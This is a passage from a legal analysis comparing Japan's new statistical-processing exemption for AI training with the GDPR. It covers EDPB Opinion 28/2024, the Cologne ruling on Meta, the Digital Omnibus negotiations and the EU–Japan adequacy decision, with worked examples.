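Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, whether a trained model still contains personal data, a question that later troubled the Diet. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the board declined to presume that models trained on personal data are anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case.

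A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or that users could obtain it through their questions, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider every means someone could reasonably be expected to use, including attacks by outsiders.

The board listed evidence that a developer might use to show that its model is anonymous, such as how it selected its sources, what it removed, and how well the model resisted attempts at extraction and membership inference. A developer with no records of this may be unable to show anonymity. A good average score isn't enough, because the test applies to each person. The test is therefore demanding for large language models, which can memorise some passages word for word.

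Failing the test has different consequences in the two systems. In Europe, the GDPR still applies to a model that is not anonymous, so the developer needs a legal ground to keep and sell it, and may well have one. In Japan, the exemption doesn't cover a model containing information about individuals, which could make the original transfer of data unlawful. Japanese officials therefore have a stronger reason to read their test generously, as the government did in the Diet.

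The board also considered models trained unlawfully. Regulators can fine the developer, order it to correct the problem, or in serious cases make it delete the dataset or even the model. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous before using it, the GDPR no longer covers the model's operation, although the regulator can still act on the earlier breach. The board did not examine how the ban on processing sensitive data applies to training, which is the hardest issue for web crawlers.

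### The German ruling on Meta's use of public posts

A German court had to address that point five months later. Meta planned to start training its AI on 27 May 2025, using public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block the plan, and the court refused on 23 May.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found no less intrusive method that would work as well. In weighing the interests, they considered that the posts were already public, that Meta had committed to removing direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that it had told users about its plan. Users could also object or make their posts private.

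Users' public posts about their own health or beliefs raised little difficulty, because the users had made that information public themselves. For facts about other people, the judges drew on an earlier Court of Justice ruling on search engines and reasoned that the Article 9 ban takes effect only when the person concerned asks the company to remove the information. On that view, Meta could train on the post about the neighbour's chemotherapy unless the neighbour asked Meta to remove it.

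This solution is practical but fragile. The court decided the case in urgent proceedings after a summary examination, and its view does not bind courts elsewhere. The Court of Justice was stricter in December 2025, when it held that an online marketplace had to check advertisements for sensitive data before publishing them. That case concerned publication, not training, but it makes waiting for a complaint look less safe. The Cologne ruling also depended on Meta's direct contact with its own users. A developer that crawls other companies' websites has no comparable way to warn people or receive their objections.

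### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle both questions in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The proposal also included an exception to the Article 9 ban for sensitive data that remains in training material despite a developer's efforts to avoid it. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* describes another change: information would not be personal data for a company that lacks reasonable means to identify the person.

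The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their minds about Article 88c during 2026. In February the European Data Protection Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor had supported it, provided it came with safeguards. The governments rejected it in a draft of 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October they had restored it as Article 88bis, and they agreed their position on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position.

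In Cornelißen's account, the governments' text would work as follows:

- **Legal ground.** Companies could rely on legitimate interests for AI, but would still have to weigh them against people's interests.
- **Objection.** The Article 21 right would apply to all processing of personal data for AI, whatever the legal ground.
- **Sensitive data.** It could be in the training material only incidentally, as a residue. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.
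- **Pseudonymised data.** It would not count as personal data for a recipient who could not identify the people behind it.

The right to object seems weaker here than in the European Commission's version, which would have let people object without giving a reason.

The privacy group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happened "in the context of AI". It also argues that the safeguards add nothing, because the rights and duties they mention already apply. The claim that such processing would be automatically lawful goes too far if the balancing test remains, as Cornelißen says it does. But a company could tell a court that lawmakers had expressly approved of its interest, which would make the test easier to pass. noyb's argument about the safeguards is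 stronger, since most developers rely on legitimate interests, and people can already object to processing on that basis.

Supporters of looser rules are also dissatisfied. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), written before the governments restored the AI provision, recommended adopting that provision together with the exception for sensitive data. Each depends on the other. A developer with a secure legal basis for a web crawl would still break Article 9 if the crawl picked up posts about illness.

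None of this is law. The governments cannot start final negotiations until the European Parliament has a position. MLex's *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws* reports that members were aiming to vote that month. That date now looks doubtful. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks in the Parliament had paused because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. For now, European developers work under the existing GDPR, as Japanese developers work under the older consent rules.

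### The same two projects under both laws

Suppose a developer crawls the web to train a general language model and copies a public post about a neighbour's chemotherapy. Once Japan's exemption is in force, the developer may do this if it has published a notice and the training counts as statistical processing. It may even deliberately search for posts about cancer.

In the EU today, the developer would need to pass the legitimate interests test and qualify for an exception to Article 9. The neighbour has neither consented nor published the information herself, so the wording of Article 9 seems to forbid the collection unless a national law on research or statistics provides an exception. The Cologne court's reasoning would permit it until the neighbour objected. The governments' proposal would allow it only if the post was collected by accident, and the developer would have to delete the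 post on finding it. A developer that searched for posts about cancer could not use that exception.

The answer changes if the woman writes about her own chemotherapy in a public post. Japan has never required consent to collect such a post, and in Europe Article 9 no longer bars its use. The European developer still needs a legal ground, and the woman can object to the use.

Suppose a retailer holds two years of purchases by 100,000 named customers, and a developer wants the data for a demand forecast. Neither Japanese nor European law lets the retailer send names that the forecast clearly doesn't need, although Japan's rule makes an allowance where deleting them is difficult.

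In Japan, the retailer and the developer publish their notices, sign an agreement under Article 30-2(5), and can then transfer the records. In Europe, both companies need a legal ground. The retailer must also check that the new use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, and tell customers before the new use starts. The developer must normally inform them too, within a month, unless they already have the information. A company can publish a general notice instead if contacting people would take disproportionate effort. That may well apply to a web crawl, but it is harder to claim when the retailer has every customer's email address.

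If 2,000 of the 100,000 customers object, the European companies will usually have to leave out their data, while the Japanese companies could keep it. Losing 2% of the data would hardly make the forecast less accurate.

The difference is greatest when the data comes from a hospital rather than a retailer. Under the Japanese exemption, a hospital could share unpublished medical histories for qualifying statistical processing without asking patients. A European hospital needs explicit consent or a law that permits this use. The EU is creating such a legal basis through the European Health Data Space, whose main rules on reusing records start to apply in March 2029. Developers will then be able to train on health records, but only with a permit and in a secure system, and patients will be able to opt out.

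The table compares the GDPR as it stands with the Japanese exemption as enacted.

| Point | Japan's exemption | GDPR | Which is stricter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Statistical processing that meets fixed conditions | Usually legitimate interests, after weighing people's interests | Europe, as a rule |
| Sensitive data | Covered on much the same terms as other data | Banned unless an exception applies | Europe, by a wide margin |
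| Notice | A public notice; in a transfer, it names both parties | Notice to each person, unless that takes disproportionate effort; types of recipient may be enough | Europe on reaching people, Japan on naming recipients |
| Objection | No general right | Yes, for reasons connected with the person's situation | Europe |
| Later use and sharing | Only the announced statistical work; almost no onward sharing | New uses and recipients possible with a legal ground and a compatible purpose | Japan |
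| Regulator's role | Sets the low-risk activities in advance; can order and fine, but does not approve projects | Can investigate, ban and fine; companies must consult it first if serious risks remain | Europe |
| Maximum fine | What the company gained from the violation, with an increase for repeat offenders | 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Europe |

European regulators can fine a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros up to 400 million euros. They can also fine a company for poor security, which Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission cannot do.

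Japan's limits on later use are an important difference from European law. A developer that has trained a forecasting model under the Japanese exemption cannot rely on it to use the same records to predict which customers will leave, whereas a European developer may be able to find a legal ground for doing so. The Japanese exemption will be easier for a company that knows exactly what statistical model it wants, but European law may be easier for one that wants to experiment with ordinary customer data or score individual customers.

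### The adequacy decision of 2019

Both laws also matter when personal data is transferred from Europe to Japan. The GDPR restricts transfers to countries outside the European Economic Area, but a company needs no special permission if the European Commission has found that the country protects data adequately. The Court of Justice requires that protection to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though the country's law does not have to match the GDPR article by article. On 23 January 2019 the Commission adopted an adequacy decision for Japanese businesses covered by the APPI. Japan recognised European protection at the same time, so data could move freely in both directions.

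Japanese law did not reach that standard alone, so the Commission in Tokyo wrote supplementary rules for data that arrives under the decision. The Commission's slides of April 2025 list them as an extra layer for data from the EU and the UK, which companies must follow in addition to the act and its guidelines. Among other things, Japanese companies must:

- treat information about sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership as sensitive
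- record the purpose for which they received the data and stay within it
- obtain informed consent before sending the data on to another country, unless that country or the recipient guarantees equivalent protection
- treat data as anonymised only if nobody can reverse the process

After the first review of the decision in 2023, the Commission added a rule that limits the use of pseudonymised information from Europe to statistical purposes.

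### Can a company use European data under the exemption?

Suppose a Tokyo hotel group receives the names, stays and meal choices of 30,000 guests from its French subsidiary so that it can manage their bookings. It later wants to give the records to an AI company that forecasts demand for hotel rooms. Article 30-2 lifts the act's own limit on changing purposes and does not exclude data from Europe. But the supplementary rules tie the hotel group to the purpose for which it received the records, and managing bookings does not include forecasting for another company's product.

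The amended act does not clearly settle which rule prevails. The supplementary rules exist to add protection that the act lacks, so letting an exception in the act override them would defeat much of their purpose. But European law treats statistical use as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, and the 2023 rule accepts statistical use of pseudonymised European data. The Commission could therefore allow the hotel group's project if the group first replaced the names with codes.

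Until the Commission settles the point, the hotel group would be wise to leave out the French guests' records. It would also need to know how it obtained each record. If it had offered rooms directly to people in France through its own website, the GDPR could apply to the Tokyo company itself, and no Japanese exemption would release it from those rules. If the French subsidiary had sent the records under a contract with standard European privacy clauses, those clauses would also restrict how the records could be used.

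### Does the amendment endanger the decision?

In 2019, the European Commission found Japanese protection adequate partly because companies needed consent to acquire sensitive data or share personal data. The first reason for concern is that the amendment removes both requirements for statistical processing. A European patient's records could in theory pass from a Japanese hospital to a developer with the patient's name attached, and the patient could not object. The Commission must monitor developments in Japan and can suspend, amend or repeal its decision if protection falls too far.

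The 2026 amendment also introduces fines, makes orders easier to issue, and gives people more control over facial data and children's data. These changes strengthen the Japanese system and should count in its favour. European law already allows much AI training without consent, and the governments' position on the Digital Omnibus would write this into the GDPR. The European Commission would find it awkward to condemn Japan for dropping consent in general while proposing Article 88c in the EU. It could object much more consistently to the sharing of unpublished sensitive data, because its own proposal covers only sensitive data that remains despite developers' efforts to avoid it.

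Members of the Diet also considered European law. The second point of each of the two supplementary resolutions, as reproduced by Watanabe, mentions consistency with the GDPR.

The risk to the decision seems low, and Japan can reduce it without changing the act. The Commission could amend the supplementary rules to keep sensitive data from Europe out of the exemption, or require companies to pseudonymise European data and let people object. Critics in Japan would surely notice that this protects European patients better than Japanese ones. Since 2019, the supplementary rules have already given some information from Europe stronger protection than the same information collected in Japan.

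The GDPR requires the European Commission to review adequacy decisions at least every four years, so the next review of Japan's is due around 2027. By then Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission may have finished its rules on low-risk activities and foreign recipients, but companies will probably not yet have used the exemption, so European officials would have to judge it by its text and safeguards alone.
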